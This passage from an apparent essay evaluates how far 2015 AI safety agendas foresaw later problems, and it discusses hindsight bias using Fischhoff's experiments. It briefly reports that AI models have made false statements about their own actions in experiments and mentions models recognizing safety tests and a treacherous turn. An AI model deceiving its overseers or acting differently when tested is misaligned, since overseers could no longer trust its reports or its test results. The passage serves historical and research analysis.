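| AI systems have moral standing | Absent (2014–2015 agendas) | Similar (Asaro) | Similar (Asaro) | Named (2015) |

Which kind of document is best depends on the problem. Deception appeared early in the agendas, interacting agents in the portfolio, and state power in Open Philanthropy's writeups, which were also the only documents to name moral standing. Goal misgeneralisation isn't clearly stated in any of them, although it is the kind of technical problem that agenda writers knew most about.

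How good the record looks depends heavily on what counts as a match. Six of the 20 cells are marked "stated". A more generous count that also includes "named" and "similar" brings the total to 19.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable after learning it. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

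Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won. This group put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among people who had heard no result, so even a false outcome seemed more predictable once people had been told it happened. In another experiment in the same paper, *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

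A historian who reads the 2015 documents today knows which problems later became prominent, and that can make a vague phrase look like a prediction. In Bostrom's phrase "irresponsible governments", "irresponsible" could just as easily mean careless as dictatorial, and the rest of the summary is about unregulated development and policy that comes too late. Someone who has just read about AI-enabled coups may well see a warning about dictators, but the phrase would have fitted even better if the main worry of 2026 had been governments that failed to regulate AI. Because it fits several different futures, it is weak evidence that Bostrom foresaw the concern about coups.

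Biological weapons are on Bengio's list, and in 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Neither Russell and colleagues' priorities document nor FLI's project summaries mention biological weapons. Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks in early 2015, but the main text of its cause report on AI doesn't connect the two subjects.

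In 2016 Karnofsky wrote about AI "enabling/accelerating the development of one or more enormously powerful technologies", which terrorists might use. This description is broad enough to cover new kinds of bomb, or technologies that nobody has yet imagined, so only a generous reader would count it as a prediction of AI-assisted bioweapons. The record would have looked worse if the table had included biological weapons as a sixth row.

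Long documents full of general worries will also produce some matches by luck. Suppose the record contains 40 vaguely worded concerns, and each has a one in ten chance of seeming to match some problem that later becomes prominent. The chance of at least one match is then

`1 − 0.9^40 ≈ 98.5%`

and a reader should expect about four. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why it is misleading to collect apparent successes without counting the concerns that came to nothing.

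Hindsight can also make a claim look good even though it was wrong when its author made it. In his 2015 project summary, Selman reported a general consensus among AI researchers that progress was accelerating, and a belief that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. This was too strong as a description of opinion in 2015, though the progress of the past few years makes it look shrewd. In the surveys that Open Philanthropy cited that August, many researchers gave a substantial probability to something similar in 10 to 40 years, which is a much weaker view than agreeing that it would happen within 20.

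The same bias makes reasonable omissions look like oversights. Russell and colleagues don't discuss AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them, an omission that stands out now that models have made false statements about their own actions in experiments. In January 2015, well-known learning systems played Atari games and labelled photographs. None could lie plausibly about its own behavior or work out that it was being tested, so researchers who wanted to run experiments on deception would have had little to work with. Russell and colleagues also cite Bostrom's book repeatedly, so they had probably come across the idea of a treacherous turn.

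That doesn't excuse every gap. Soares and Fallenstein had included deception in their agenda only weeks earlier, so listing it was clearly possible. It is fairer to judge an omission by what other people were writing in the same months than by what everyone knows now. By that standard, leaving out deception was a choice that others made differently, and leaving out models that recognize safety tests was hardly a failure.

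The best protection would be to have people code the documents without knowing which problems later became prominent. A researcher could give them a list that mixed the five problems here with others that had seemed just as plausible in 2015 but did not become prominent. But almost everyone who knows enough about AI safety to do the coding would already know which were which, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that asking them to ignore what they know wouldn't be enough.
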